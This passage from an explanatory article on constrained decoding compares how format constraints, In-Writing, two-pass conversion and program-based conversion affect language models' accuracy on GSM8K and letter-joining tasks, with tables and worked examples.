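These GSM8K gains may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Only 96.3 per cent of Llama's answers in the first column followed the format. If the scoring program counted the rest as wrong, Llama got 85.5 per cent of its readable answers right (82.3 / 96.3), about the same as with DECO-G. The same calculation gives 92.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, slightly above its DECO-G score. Only Qwen2.5-7B, at 85.3 per cent, still scores higher with DECO-G.

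Deng and colleagues did not compare DECO-G with free reasoning followed by conversion, so its advantage over that simpler approach is unknown. On a second task, rating news summaries, DECO-G's average rank correlation with human ratings was at most 0.009 higher than the best alternative's.

Each language model needs its own hidden Markov model. Preparing one took about 57 hours on a graphics processor, almost all of it spent generating the training text. Deng and colleagues estimate that a streamlined version adds about 0.5 per cent to the arithmetic for each token, but complex formats would require more.

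### The October 2026 comparison

*Constrained Decoding*, by four of the researchers behind In-Writing, compares three of these strategies: reasoning inside a JSON field, using In-Writing, and passing the model's prose to Qwen3-32B for conversion. The table shows results with constraints on both the format and the permitted answers. The second task is to join the last letters of eight names.

| Model and task | JSON with reasoning | In-Writing | Two-pass |
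|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 63.4% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, eight names | 2.4% | 28.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, eight names | 0% | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, eight names | 62.7% | 70.5% | 68.2% |

On GSM8K, In-Writing scored 0.4 to 2.8 points higher than two-pass conversion for all nine models, and up to 12.4 points higher than JSON. On the names task, two-pass conversion scored higher than In-Writing for four of the nine models. The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored nearly as well on the names task when reasoning in JSON (81.1 per cent) as with In-Writing (83.9 per cent).

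Response length may explain part of the gap for small models. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 129 tokens per GSM8K answer in JSON and 201 with In-Writing.

The study also proves that a late constraint is safe under certain conditions. For a fixed piece of reasoning, the probability of sampling the right answer becomes:

p_masked(right answer) = p(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step of the right answer. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't lower the right answer's probability.

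As with greedy decoding, this holds only if answers in any other format count as wrong. The reasoning must also be the same with and without the mask. In-Writing meets this second condition if the mask starts only after the model has finished, but a mask applied during the reasoning can change it.

Most of In-Writing's gain from constraints came from rules about the answer's content. On a version with four names, enforcing JSON left Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 53.6 per cent, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 per cent. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters of Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy as a, a, d and y, but joined them as "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it gave "aady".

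This repairs a representational failure, because the right letters were already in the text. The rule didn't supply the answer, since it allows more than 450,000 strings.

### Errors in the last step

A separate answer field creates another opportunity for error. In one GSM8K response printed by Nguyen and colleagues, the model wrote "The final answer is $52,500", then put 52 in the answer field. If the field allowed only digits, the mask would have blocked the comma, and the model may have ended the number there. In another response, the model wrote 0 in the text and 30 in the field.

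Both written answers were already wrong (the correct ones were 25,000 and 10), so copying them incorrectly did not change the scores. The same mistake would turn a correct written answer into a wrong final one without any warning. Nguyen and colleagues did not count how often this happens. A program could catch many such errors by removing commas and currency signs, then comparing the field with the last stated answer.

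### Letting a program do the conversion

When the conversion follows a fixed rule, ordinary software can do it without another model. Suppose a question asks for 157 + 86 in octal. The model works in decimal and writes 243, and a program then divides repeatedly by 8:

- 243 ÷ 8 = 30, remainder 3
- 30 ÷ 8 = 3, remainder 6
- 3 ÷ 8 = 0, remainder 3

The remainders, read from last to first, give 363. This is correct, because 3 × 64 + 6 × 8 + 3 = 243.

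The program must read the answer in the notation the model used. If the model had already converted its answer to octal and written 363, the program would treat that as a decimal number and produce 553, which is valid octal and would pass a format check. A digit 8 or 9 would show that the input was not octal, but 363 is valid in both notations.

It is therefore safest to ask for decimal explicitly and to use questions with known answers to check that the model complies. A label alone isn't enough, because a program that relied on the label in Mistral Small 4's answer about the boards, 3630 metres, would have left the error in place.

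A conversion program also can't correct a wrong value. If the model wrongly writes 242, the program will return 362, the octal form of the same wrong number. And if the question gives its numbers in octal, the model may misread them before adding them, unless the program converts those too.

### When the model has to answer at once

These methods can fix format violations and conversion failures when the right value is already in the text. They can also prevent computational failures caused by too little room for intermediate steps. But if the model miscounts or makes an arithmetic error while reasoning freely, the final step will usually just put the wrong value in the required format.

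All of these methods depend on text that comes before the answer. If the first token has to be the answer, CRANE and In-Writing amount to ordinary masking, and a converter has no reasoning to read. For the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, requiring an immediate answer lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 84.9 to 16.1 per cent.

The loss was much smaller on the science questions, which mainly require the model to recall a fact. The base version even did better on these when it answered immediately, scoring 72.7 per cent compared with 38.3 per cent when it reasoned freely.

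The calendar failures are harder to repair when the model has to answer immediately. Llama-3.1-8B may have the sum 14 in its hidden state, but a program can convert it to February only if the model writes it down, which it can't do when the format permits only the name of a month.

An application can show users only the final answer, but the model still has to generate the extra reasoning tokens. If that takes too long or costs too much, a developer can try rewording the question or retraining part of the model, as Garcia did for counting.
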